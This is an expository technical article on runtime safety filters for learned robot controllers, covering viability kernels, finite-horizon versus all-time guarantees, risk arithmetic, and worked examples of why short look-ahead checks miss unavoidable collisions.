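# Runtime safety filters for learned robot controllers: short-horizon checks and long-term viability

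## What a safety filter is and the terms it rests on

A runtime safety filter is a layer of software between a robot's controller and its motors. While the robot runs, the filter checks each action the controller outputs and changes or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Engineers add one when they cannot fully verify the controller itself, for instance because it is a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. Runtime assurance is the wider practice of using a monitor and a trusted backup to constrain an unverified controller while the system runs.

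Most filters look ahead only one step or a few seconds, but the robot has to stay safe for as long as it runs. An action can pass a short check and still leave the robot in a state where a crash is unavoidable. Whether a filter can approve such an action depends on exactly what it checks, so a few terms need defining.

### One control cycle

*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a mobile robot that guides a human handler. In each control cycle, a learned navigation policy turns an observation from the robot's sensors into a proposed action, here a forward and a sideways velocity. A controller that pursues the goal is called the task policy. Before the robot executes the action, the safety filter compares it with the raw points from the LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby surfaces. If one velocity component would carry the robot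 too close to an obstacle, the filter changes that component and leaves the rest of the action alone. The motors carry out the result, and the cycle repeats.

Milo needs the filter partly because its policy puts the handler's safety ahead of the robot's, so it may steer the robot close to a wall to leave the person more room. The same filter also protects Milo when it navigates with a conventional planner, whose map misses obstacles in the cameras' blind spots along the robot's sides.

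The policy and the filter can run at different rates. In the simulations of *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), one of the navigation policies issues a command five times a second, so a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 20 centimetres between commands. The filter in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) evaluates the current state 200 times a second. That filter has no model of the task and can change only the command, so all progress towards the goal has to come from the controller. If the controller steers into a dead end, the filter will keep the robot from hitting the far wall but won't help it get out.

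### Why the check sits outside the policy

A trained network is hard to verify. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the scale and opacity of modern learning methods. The overview also lists the guarantees for each family of methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error without a model of the robot's dynamics, it lists "none intrinsic".

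Testing alone does not make up for this where the stakes are high. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that commercial aviation requires evidence of safety against any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

A separate filter gives the engineer something smaller to analyse. The analysis can ignore the task, because the filter only has to keep the state within bounds. It also does not get harder as the policy grows, and Hobbs and colleagues add that nobody has to repeat it when the policy changes. This may be the main attraction for a team that retrains its policy every week. In the guide-dog case, the same filter works with a learned policy and a hand-built planner. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*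 also pairs a camera-only filter with two different policies, one that imitates an expert planner and one trained by reinforcement learning.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha imagines a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that somebody has verified. The system runs the fast program, checks whether its output is sorted, and falls back on the slow program if the output is wrong or late. The combination always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is. Control is harder than sorting in one respect, since there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha notes that the system only needs to establish that the command will leave it in a state that the simple, trusted controller can still handle.

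Hobbs and colleagues say that a filter is no substitute for some confidence in the controller behind it. They also warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real machine differs significantly from that model. Because the safety argument leaves out the network, it depends entirely on the model, the sensors and the trusted manoeuvre.

### Which states are safe

The usual model of a robot for this purpose is a rule that produces the next state from the present one:

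x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k))

Here k counts the control cycles. The state x holds everything about the robot and its surroundings needed to predict what happens next. For a drone, it includes position, velocity and obstacle locations. The action u comes from a set U of commands that the motors can deliver. The disturbance d comes from a set D and represents whatever the model leaves out, such as wind, worn motors or modelling error. Time advances in steps because the computer issues commands in steps, but the robot must also stay safe between them.

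*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review that brings most of the field under one framework, uses the example of a drone flying towards a building to separate two sets that people easily confuse. The failure set F contains the states that the designer forbids outright, in this case those in which the drone is touching something. The constraint set is everything outside F. If the drone is still two metres from the building but flying too fast to stop or turn away, it is in the constraint set because it has not yet failed, but it can no longer avoid a collision. Roboticists call such a state an inevitable collision state; a more general name is a state with no safe continuation.

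These states need not lie close to an obstacle. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning (2020), describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave full of narrow corridors. The plane cannot hover, so once it is inside, there may be no sequence of actions that avoids a crash, even if it still has plenty of air around it. The same is true of states outside the cave from which the plane can no longer avoid entering it.

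A safe set therefore has to satisfy a stronger condition than the absence of a collision. A set Ω is controlled-invariant if some control policy π can keep the system inside it for ever, which in symbols means

f(x, π(x), d) ∈ Ω for every x in Ω and every d in D.

If Ω also shares no states with F, it is a safe set. The definition only sets a condition on a single step, but a robot that can always stay in the set for one more step can stay in it indefinitely.

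Finding some safe set is usually easy. In a static environment, all the states in which the robot stands still without touching anything form one, and the policy that keeps the robot there is to do nothing. But a robot confined to that set is useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. The designer therefore wants a large safe set. The largest is the viability kernel, Ω*, which contains every state from which the robot can stay safe forever. The doomed drone's state is in the constraint set but outside the kernel.

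None of these sets measures progress. LaValle gives the example of a car with no reverse gear in a dead-end alley. The car can stop and stay still, so it is not in an inevitable collision state, but it can never leave the alley.

### Monitor, intervention and fallback

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter into three parts. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), already in use on fighter aircraft, has all three. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn above Arizona and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The filter's structure is the same even though the unverified controller here was a human.

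The monitor determines whether the current course of action is acceptable. In Auto GCAS, it predicts the path a recovery would take if it began now and compares that path, with a margin, to a stored terrain map. Monitors that simulate the future in this way are called rollout-based. A value-based monitor instead evaluates a function, usually prepared in advance, whose sign indicates whether a state or an action is safe.

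The fallback policy is the control law the filter can switch to, in this case the roll and the pull-up. For a wheeled robot it is often just braking. A fallback policy need not come with any proof, but the narrower term "backup policy" means one proven to bring the system safely into a known safe set and keep it there. A fallback matters even if it never runs during an entire mission, because the monitor, according to Hsu and colleagues, is meant to preserve the option of using it.

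The intervention scheme determines what happens to an action that fails the check. Suppose the task policy commands 1.0 m/s towards a chair, and the check allows at most 0.6 m/s. A switching filter discards the command and applies the fallback, so the robot brakes. A filter that makes a minimal correction sends 0.6 m/s instead. It picks the action u that passes the check and minimises ‖u − u_task‖², the squared distance from the task policy's command u_task.

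Switching is simple and easy to analyse, but it can produce jerky motion. If the task policy keeps steering the robot towards the edge of the safe set, control flips back and forth between the policy and the fallback, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues mention that this can wear actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. A minimal correction is smoother but requires solving an optimisation problem in every cycle. The choice between the two methods affects how the robot moves and how much of its task it completes, but it does not by itself make a filter safe, because even a gentle correction can produce an unsafe action if the safety check is flawed.

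### The perfect filter

If somebody could hand the engineer the viability kernel, the rest would be short work. For each state x, collect the actions that keep the next state inside the kernel whatever the disturbance does:

U_s(x) = { u ∈ U : f(x, u, d) ∈ Ω* for every d ∈ D }

The perfect filter, which Hsu and colleagues also call the least-restrictive filter, passes a proposed action unchanged if it belongs to U_s(x) and otherwise replaces it with one that does. If the robot starts inside the kernel, U_s(x) is never empty, because the kernel is controlled-invariant and so at least one action keeps the state within it. That action leaves the robot in the kernel, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The filter therefore cannot approve an action that leaves the robot with no safe continuation. It is also as permissive as a filter with this guarantee can be, because any action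 it rejects would, under some disturbance, take the robot to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety.

This filter looks one step ahead. A short look-ahead is therefore not a flaw in itself, as long as the check at the end of it tests whether the state is in the kernel. A check that tests only for a collision establishes much less, even if it looks further ahead.

Hsu and colleagues also conclude that, with a perfect filter, a task policy designed without regard for safety can perform as well as the best safe policy. One team could therefore build the filter without knowing the task while another trained the policy without considering crashes, and the robot would lose no performance. Real filters only approximate a perfect one, so their builders cannot count on this result.

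The kernel is hard to compute. A state belongs to it only if some way of acting would keep the robot safe forever under every possible disturbance. The standard numerical method checks this on a grid that covers the state space, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables make a trillion cells, and a drone needs twelve variables just for its own position, orientation and their rates of change. LaValle writes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region of inevitable collision, which is the kernel's complement.

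Builders therefore use approximations, and each kind has a drawback. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most methods for approximating the set of inevitable collision states are either overly conservative or fail to give a proper guarantee. A smaller safe set keeps the guarantee but makes the filter block some safe actions. A learned approximation can be larger but may be wrong in places. In one hardware run reported in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, the learned safety value briefly fell below zero, meaning the state had left the supposedly safe set. The physical margin around the robot prevented a collision while the filter recovered.

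### A robot and a wall

A vehicle moving in a straight line towards an obstacle is a simple enough system to work out by hand, and both Hobbs and colleagues and LaValle use a version of it. In this example, a robot at distance d from a wall is driving towards it at speed v. The robot cannot steer around the wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². Here d stands for distance, and there is no disturbance for now.

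The state is the pair (d, v). In each cycle of length Δt the task policy proposes an acceleration a, which cannot be lower than −2 m/s², and while the robot is moving forward the state changes according to

d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k)·Δt − ½·a(k)·Δt²

v(k+1) = v(k) + a(k)·Δt

The failure set contains the states with d below zero, in which the robot has driven into the wall. All other states form the constraint set, including one in which the robot is ten centimetres from the wall at 3 m/s and can no longer avoid hitting it. The natural fallback policy is to brake at full strength until the robot stops, then keep it still. The remaining questions are which pairs of distance and speed belong to the viability kernel, and which of the others would pass a check that predicts only the next cycle or the next second.

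### Where the ideas came from

Software engineers, mathematicians and roboticists developed these ideas separately. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented Simplex, an architecture originally meant to let operators upgrade control and radar software on a running system even if the new module had faults. By 2001, as Crenshaw (2008) recounts, Sha had described it as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance controller, which is close to how people use it with learned policies today. Viability theory dates from 1976, and Jean-Pierre Aubin published a book on it in 1991. It seeks the starting states from which at least one evolution satisfies a set of constraints forever, and these states form the viability kernel. In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* formally defined the complementary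 set, the states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does, for both fixed and moving obstacles. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* later adapted an algorithm for approximating the kernel to robot motion, and ensured safety without a time limit in two special cases.

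## Deciding what the filter must guarantee

The claim that a filter "keeps the robot safe" can't be checked, because it leaves open whether a scraped table leg counts as a failure, whether safety has to last a minute or a year, and whether the claim still holds on a wet floor. Suppose the robot from the earlier wall example now works among people in a warehouse. A checkable claim might be that the robot never touches anybody while it is moving, for as long as it runs, provided that it starts from rest, the floor allows it to brake at 2 m/s² or more, its sensors always detect people, and those people move at no more than 1 m/s.

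That sentence specifies the failure, the starting state, the duration, and the disturbances and operating conditions the filter must handle. It includes no probability, so a single collision under those conditions refutes it. It covers only collisions, so the robot could tip over without violating it.

The starting state matters because no filter can keep a robot safe if it is already in a state with no safe continuation. German law makes a similar distinction. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, describe a 2021 amendment that requires automated vehicles to avoid and reduce damage and sets separate rules for unavoidable damage. They conclude that the vehicle needs a formal way to tell avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. A car that treats a collision as unavoidable too early may miss its chance to swerve,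 and one that does so too late has no time to prepare for the impact.

### Four ways to write it down

A perfect filter gives all-time robust safety. With F for the failure set and D for the set of disturbances, Hsu and colleagues write this as

x(k) ∉ F for every k ≥ 0 and every d(0), d(1), … in D.

The formula does not cover disturbances outside D, such as those caused by a floor more slippery than the designer assumed. It also does not cover the time between control steps.

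All-time probabilistic safety replaces the set of disturbances with a probability distribution over them and accepts a small risk δ:

P( x(k) ∉ F for every k ≥ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Hsu and colleagues treat the two conditions as equivalent if δ is zero and the distribution covers all of D. With any larger δ, the robot may fail even though every modelling assumption holds. They accept this for a robot vacuum cleaner, where failures may be tolerable if they are rare enough, but they are wary of it for cars. Fatal road events are often unlikely because they are extreme, so a car could fail every time it meets one and still count as statistically safe.

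A finite-horizon claim stops the clock at step H:

P( x(k) ∉ F for k = 0, 1, …, H ) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) calls a policy with this property "K-step δ-safe", where K is the horizon H. A robust version of the claim requires safety up to step H for every disturbance in D. Neither version covers step H + 1, so the robot may reach the end of the horizon in a state with no safe continuation.

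Some published filters use this kind of definition. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) counts a trajectory as safe if it stays out of the failure set over a finite horizon. The probabilistic guarantee in its title concerns unnecessary interventions, not the probability of collision. The filter should override the task policy only when its chance of drawing a safe sequence of actions at random is at most a chosen ε.

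The per-step claim looks almost the same as the finite-horizon one:

P( x(k) ∉ F ) ≥ 1 − δ for every k.

Here "for every k" stands outside the probability, so the claim limits the risk at each step but does not directly limit the risk of failing at some point during the mission. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) warns against confusing these two risks, because under a per-step guarantee the probability that the robot has stayed safe throughout can shrink towards zero as the mission goes on.

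### One in a million per step

Suppose a filter runs ten times a second and the chance of a violation in any one step is one in a million. An eight-hour shift contains 8 × 3,600 × 10 = 288,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation during the shift is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^288,000 ≈ 25%.

Steps are rarely independent, since a gust of wind or a badly localised wall affects many of them in a row. The union bound (Boole's inequality) doesn't require independence. It limits the probability of at least one violation to the sum of the per-step probabilities, which here is 28.8%. The true probability can be much lower if violations cluster, and it is one in a million in the extreme case where either every step fails or none does. The per-step figure therefore only shows that the risk for the shift is between 0.0001% and 28.8%.

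A per-step violation probability is also hard to interpret without the control rate. At 200 steps a second, the same shift has 5.76 million steps, so a one-in-a-million chance of violation at each step, independent of the others, gives a 99.7% chance of at least one violation during the shift.

A stronger kind of per-step bound does not require independence. Lederer and colleagues bound the chance that the robot leaves a safe region in the next step, starting from any state inside it. If that chance is never more than p, the robot stays inside for K steps with probability at least (1 − p)^K. With p at one in a million, the 25% becomes a guaranteed upper limit on the risk for the shift. The guaranteed probability of safety still decays exponentially with the number of steps.

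Designers can also calculate the risk allowed at each step from the risk allowed over a whole shift. To keep the risk below 1% per shift, they can divide 0.01 by the shift's 288,000 steps, which limits the risk at each step to one in 28.8 million. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, note that this division can make the controller more conservative than the mission requires.

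The same sum works for longer blocks of time. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee over the next n steps and adds up the failure probabilities of consecutive blocks, so the bound on the total grows linearly with time. That may be fine for a short drive, but if each two-second block carried a risk of one in 10,000, the bound for an eight-hour shift would be 144%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

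### Where the randomness comes from

If every step carries some fixed minimum risk of failure, however well the robot acts, it will eventually fail, and no filter can guarantee safety for all time with a probability above zero. Cordiano and colleagues work out when such a guarantee is possible. A robot can fail for the first time only once, so the probability that it ever fails is the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the first failure happens at that step. To keep this infinite sum below the allowed limit δ, the risk of a first failure has to fall quickly over time.

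A system can meet the condition if its disturbances are bounded and its controller withstands all of them. Cordiano and colleagues show that a system can also meet it with unbounded disturbances, if it settles towards a safe resting point and the noise dies down as it settles. A delivery robot that spends all day weaving through crowds probably doesn't behave like this, so stating a mission length is more honest.

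A permanent guarantee is also possible if the only chance involved is whether the learned models' error bounds hold, and this is settled once. In *Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs via Decentralized Navigation Functions* (2026), each drone in a group has a learned model with an error bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δᵢ for drone i. If all the bounds hold and the filter can find an admissible command, the drones keep their minimum distance forever. With five drones and a 1% risk for each, all the bounds hold with probability at least 95%. The total risk grows with the number of drones but not with flight time. The drawback is that a wrong bound stays wrong, and the theorem doesn't cover any flight that relies on it.

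Some guarantees contain two probabilities. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) uses recorded data to calibrate how far the real trajectory may stray from the planned one. With confidence 1 − β over the calibration data, the chance of a violation during one planning horizon is at most ε. "95% safe" in a specification could refer to either probability, so a reader should ask which one is meant. This guarantee assumes that the controller carries out the whole plan, but controllers of this type replan at every step. Cordiano and colleagues point out that this makes the actual probability of violation hard to assess.

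### How much to promise when other things move

If people and vehicles can move as they like, a robot cannot guarantee that nothing will ever touch it, because somebody may walk into it while it stands in a corner. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves a series of guarantees, each of which gives the robot a different share of the responsibility for avoiding collisions. The proofs use a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The results hold for any values of the robot's speed, braking and reaction time, as long as the model describes the robot correctly.

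**Static safety** means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle, and the proof assumes that obstacles never move. Let v be the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and Δt the longest time between two control decisions. The robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is more than

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(½AΔt² + vΔt).

The first term is the stopping distance. The second accounts for the robot accelerating at full power until its next decision and then having to brake away the extra speed. If the distance is too short, the robot brakes, which the previous check has shown to be safe. The guarantee requires an upper limit on Δt, because without one the controller might never run.

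**Passive safety** means that the robot is at rest before any contact happens. Obstacles may now move in any direction and change course at will, but the designer has to know their maximum speed V. The required distance grows by

V·(v/b + (A/b + 1)Δt),

which is how far an obstacle can travel before the robot has come to a stop.

Passive safety permits the robot to be hit while standing still, and even to stop where a collision is certain, such as right in front of a forklift that can no longer stop in time. Mitsch and colleagues write that such a robot may "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". The guarantee still has some value, because a stationary robot adds no speed of its own to the impact. And if everything that moves obeys passive safety, there are no collisions.

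**Passive friendly safety** requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. The designer must then know their minimum braking power bₒ and maximum reaction time τ, and the required distance grows by V²/(2bₒ) + τV. The robot also has to start far enough from everybody else, even if it starts at rest. The proof establishes that the other party can stop in time. If a driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the collision still happens even though the robot met the requirement.

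Stronger guarantees require more clearance. For a robot that drives at 1 m/s, accelerates at up to 1 m/s², brakes at 2 m/s² and decides ten times a second, static safety requires about 0.41 metres. If people nearby move at up to 1 m/s, passive safety requires 1.06 metres. If those people take half a second to react and then slow down at 1 m/s², passive friendly safety requires 2.06 metres.

Mitsch and colleagues also calculate how fast a robot can go in a given space. In a corridor with 1.25 metres of clearance, one of their example robots can drive at up to 1.48 m/s under static safety and 0.77 m/s under passive safety. At a door with 0.25 metres of clearance, its limit under passive safety falls to 0.12 m/s. Another example robot, with a slower control cycle and faster obstacles around it, cannot drive through the door at all. A robot held to the strongest guarantee on the list may therefore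 be unable to do its job.

A passively safe robot may have to stop when somebody is close behind it, even if driving on would take it out of danger. For such cases, Mitsch and colleagues add passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles within its field of view and requires it to be able to stop before it leaves the area its sensors cover. Anything approaching from outside that field must avoid the robot, so this guarantee suits road lanes better than crowded rooms.

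### Average costs and collision counts

Reinforcement learning has its own way of stating a safety requirement, and it promises something different. In the formulation that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as one of the most popular, the designer assigns a cost c to unsafe behaviour and limits its expected total:

E[ Σ γᵏ c(x(k), u(k)) ] ≤ ξ.

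The sum runs over one episode, ξ is the budget, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later costs. The budget applies to the average over many episodes. Suppose each episode is one shift, each step inside the failure set costs 1, there is no discount, and the budget is 10. A policy that spends ten steps in the failure set every shift meets the budget. So does a policy that avoids the failure set for 99 shifts and spends 1,000 steps in it during the hundredth.

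Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision one minute into the episode counts about 0.25% as much as one at the start.

An expected-cost limit can still imply a limit on mission risk. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the expected number of violating steps. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 therefore keeps mission risk at or below 1%, while a budget of 1 or more puts no limit on it. However, a low mission risk doesn't guarantee a low expected cost. A robot that crashes in 1% of missions and then lies in the failure set for 1,000 steps averages ten violating steps per mission, a thousand times the budget of 0.01.

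Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the designer directly constrain the probability of staying safe over a whole episode. They prove that, with high probability, training violates this constraint by at most an amount that depends on the bias of its estimates and the number of trial runs. They also trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone using a practical version of the method, which they acknowledge does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. Even where the theorem applies, it only limits the probability that the policy fails during an episode, whereas a filter checks individual actions.

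In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) observe that an optimiser that minimises the average cost of all trajectories may favour failures, up to the permitted risk, because some unsafe trajectories have a low cost. For example, a crashed drone uses very little battery. They propose minimising only the cost of the trajectories that stay safe.

An observed collision rate is an even weaker guarantee, though it may be the best evidence that the assumptions hold on a real machine. A result of no collisions in 500 runs describes only those runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that high test mileage can be deceptive if a car drove most of it on the same quiet motorway, and they regard accident rates per mile as only a rough criterion. Statistical testing can determine how many runs a given claim needs.

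### Safe under which conditions

A formal guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular kind of failure. Some people object that such guarantees promise absolute safety, a standard no machine can meet, but Hsu and colleagues call this a fundamental misinterpretation. The car industry calls the conditions a guarantee depends on the operational design domain, which may specify the type of road, the weather, the time of day or the presence of certain traffic. For the warehouse robot, it includes the grip of the floor and the speed of the people.

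The objection has some force against a claim whose conditions are missing or impossible to verify. A guarantee that assumes people never exceed 1 m/s is of little use in a building where they run for the lift. The designer can raise V, which slows the robot, or keep the robot out of that building. Mitsch and colleagues add a monitor that compares sensor measurements with what the model allows and triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping, when they don't match. The monitor can detect a person moving too fast, but only after the assumption has failed.

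*Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026), on a drone paired with a ground vehicle, claims only that the filter keeps the system in its safe set from one step to the next if the prediction is exact and an admissible command exists. It does not claim recursive feasibility, which would guarantee that such a command always exists at later steps.

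The paper also derives a bound on the effect of prediction error. If the predicted safety margin is wrong by at most e at each step, and the filter lets the margin shrink by at most a fraction r per step, the margin never falls more than e/r below zero. If the margin is a distance, an error of one centimetre and a fraction of 0.1 would give a worst case of ten centimetres below zero, which the designer could add to the robot's clearance. The paper gives no measured value for the error, so anyone who wants to use the bound has to establish one first.

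| Guarantee | What it assumes | What it does not exclude |
|---|---|---|
| All-time robust safety | A correct model, disturbances always within D, a start in a safe set | Failure under a disturbance outside D; kinds of failure that the designer left out of F |
| All-time probabilistic safety | A correct probability distribution for the uncertainty | Failure in up to a fraction δ of missions, possibly always in the same rare situation |
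| Finite-horizon safety | The same as for the all-time versions, but only up to step H | Failure after step H, including one that is already unavoidable at step H |
| Per-step probability | A correct distribution at every step | A high risk of failure over the whole mission |
| Static safety | Stationary obstacles, known brakes and reaction time | Collisions with anything that moves |
| Passive safety | Also a known maximum speed of obstacles | Being hit while standing still, even in a place where others cannot avoid the robot |
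| Passive friendly safety | Also a known minimum braking power and maximum reaction time of others | Collisions with others who could stop but do not |
| Limit on expected cost | Episodes that represent real use, a cost that reflects the harm | Severe failures in single missions; late failures, if the sum is discounted |
| Observed collision rate | Test conditions that match real use | Failures in situations that the tests did not include |

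## Why a short-horizon check can admit a state with no safe continuation

A filter can approve an action that leaves the robot with no safe continuation when its check covers less time than the robot needs to recover. For example, a robot driving towards a wall can pass the check because it won't hit the wall within the time checked, even if it can no longer avoid a collision after that.

Suppose a robot is driving toward a wall at 4 m/s. With full braking at 2 m/s², it needs 2 seconds and 4 metres to stop, so if it is less than 4 metres from the wall, it will hit it whatever it does.

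Now suppose the filter approves an action if, in the state the action leads to, the robot could still avoid the wall for another 0.5 seconds. In that time, full braking from 4 m/s covers

4 × 0.5 − ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 1.75 metres,

so at this speed the filter accepts any distance of at least 1.75 metres. A robot 2 metres from the wall passes. If it brakes as hard as it can from that moment, it hits the wall after 0.59 seconds at 2.8 m/s. The check missed the collision by less than a tenth of a second.

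### Longer horizons

For a speed v, a maximum braking rate b and a horizon of T seconds, the shortest distance that the check accepts is

- vT − ½bT² if the robot would still be moving at the end of the horizon (T < v/b)
- v²/2b if it would have stopped by then (T ≥ v/b).

Only v²/2b, the full stopping distance, is safe. If the horizon is too short, the accepted distance falls short of it by

v²/2b − (vT − ½bT²) = (v − bT)²/2b.

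After braking for T seconds, the robot is still moving at speed v − bT, so the shortfall is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. If it starts braking at the shortest accepted distance, it hits the wall at that same speed.

| Horizon | Shortest accepted distance at 4 m/s | Shortfall | Impact speed from that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.75 m | 2.25 m | 3 m/s |
| 1 s | 3 m | 1 m | 2 m/s |
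| 1.5 s | 3.75 m | 0.25 m | 1 m/s |
| 2 s | 4 m | none | no impact |

A 2-second horizon is just long enough at 4 m/s but too short at higher speeds. At 6 m/s the robot needs 9 metres to stop, but the 2-second check accepts 8 metres of clear space. The horizon has to cover the time the robot takes to stop from its top speed on the most slippery floor it is expected to operate on.

The problem comes from momentum. *The region of inevitable collision* notes that at low speeds, the states from which collision is inevitable are almost the same as the states already in collision. The two sets coincide for driftless systems, which stay where they are when no action is applied. A robot that could stop instantly would therefore need only a one-step collision check around fixed obstacles. Treating the commanded velocity as the robot's actual velocity in a filter amounts to assuming that the robot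 can stop instantly.

In two dimensions the robot may also be able to swerve, so full braking is no longer always the best response and the calculation is harder. An aircraft that cannot hover has no stopping time on which to base the horizon. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) therefore defines an inevitable collision state over paths of unlimited length. If a valley takes three minutes to fly through and ends in a cliff too high to climb, a check that looks two minutes ahead from the entrance will miss the cliff.

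### How the accepted states shrink towards the kernel

The pattern in the table holds much more widely. Let K₀ be the constraint set, and build a sequence of smaller sets from it:

Kₖ₊₁ = { x in Kₖ : some action leads to a next state in Kₖ with probability 1 }.

The finite-horizon viable set Kₖ contains the states from which the robot can avoid failure for the next k steps. These sets are nested, because a robot that can stay safe for ten steps can also stay safe for nine. Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the states common to all these sets are exactly the viability kernel, and they use this result to train a viability classifier.

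The theorem assumes that K₀ is closed (it includes its boundary) and that the set of available actions is non-empty, closed and bounded. It also assumes that a small change in the state or action changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. The wall example meets these conditions as long as the robot's acceleration is limited. A walking robot might not, because its velocity jumps when a foot hits the ground.

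The result can fail without the limit on the actions. For example, suppose a machine must pick a whole number n at the start and then crashes after n seconds. For any finite horizon, a large enough n keeps the machine safe, so every finite check passes, but no choice of n keeps it safe forever.

The theorem does not give a sufficient horizon length. For the wall robot, the sets stop shrinking once the horizon reaches the time needed to stop from top speed. If the robot has no top speed, the sets keep shrinking as the horizon grows, because for any horizon T, a robot moving faster than bT can pass the check when it is already too close to the wall to stop.

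Every finite-horizon set contains the whole viability kernel, so a filter that computes such a set exactly never blocks an action it could safely have allowed. This is probably part of its appeal. But all its errors are dangerous, because it errs only by accepting states from which failure is eventually unavoidable.

### Why checking again does not help

A later check may not catch what an earlier one missed, even though the filter runs many times a second. Suppose a filter with a 0.5-second horizon runs ten times a second, and the task policy holds the robot's speed at 4 m/s, so the robot moves 0.4 metres per cycle. The robot starts 5 metres from the wall.

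The filter approves the moves to 4.6 and 4.2 metres, where the robot can still stop in time. It then approves the move to 3.8 metres, where the robot can no longer do so, and five more moves, down to 1.8 metres. It rejects the next move, to 1.4 metres, but the collision became unavoidable half a second earlier. With full braking from 1.8 metres, the robot hits the wall at almost 3 m/s.

At 1.8 metres, even full braking fails the check. After one cycle of full braking, the robot would be 1.41 metres from the wall and moving at 3.8 m/s, but it needs 1.65 metres to brake for another half-second. The filter had acceptable actions one cycle earlier and now has none, so it lacks recursive feasibility.

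A successful check establishes only that a safe plan exists for the next T seconds. After a cycle of length Δt, T − Δt seconds of that plan remain, but the next check requires a safe plan for a full T seconds. The earlier check does not guarantee that the plan can be safely extended by the missing Δt.

Running the filter 200 times a second makes no real difference, because it then intervenes at about 1.75 metres and the robot still hits the wall at 3 m/s.

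*A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes an earlier planner that relies on frequent re-planning instead of strict inevitable-collision analysis. Each new plan uses the latest observations of other road users, which reduces uncertainty about where they will be when the car carries out its next action, but the car's stopping distance stays the same.

### The same failure in game-playing agents

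Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "shield" for a filter that checks an agent's actions against a model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested how well a short look-ahead can keep an agent safe. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault*. Before each move, their shield ran the game's emulator forward and blocked any action that did not start at least one safe sequence of a fixed length.

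With a shield that looked five steps ahead, both trained agents fully satisfied the "shallow" properties, those for which a safe strategy still exists at most ten frames before any violation. Results on many of the other properties did not improve at all. One agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and the other violated 21. In *Bowling*, for example, one property forbids missing all the pins, but the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses.

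Looking further ahead soon takes too much computation. The games have up to 18 actions per step, so an exhaustive search covers about 1.9 million sequences for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that the shield usually finds a safe sequence long before it has tried them all, but in their measurements the computation still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

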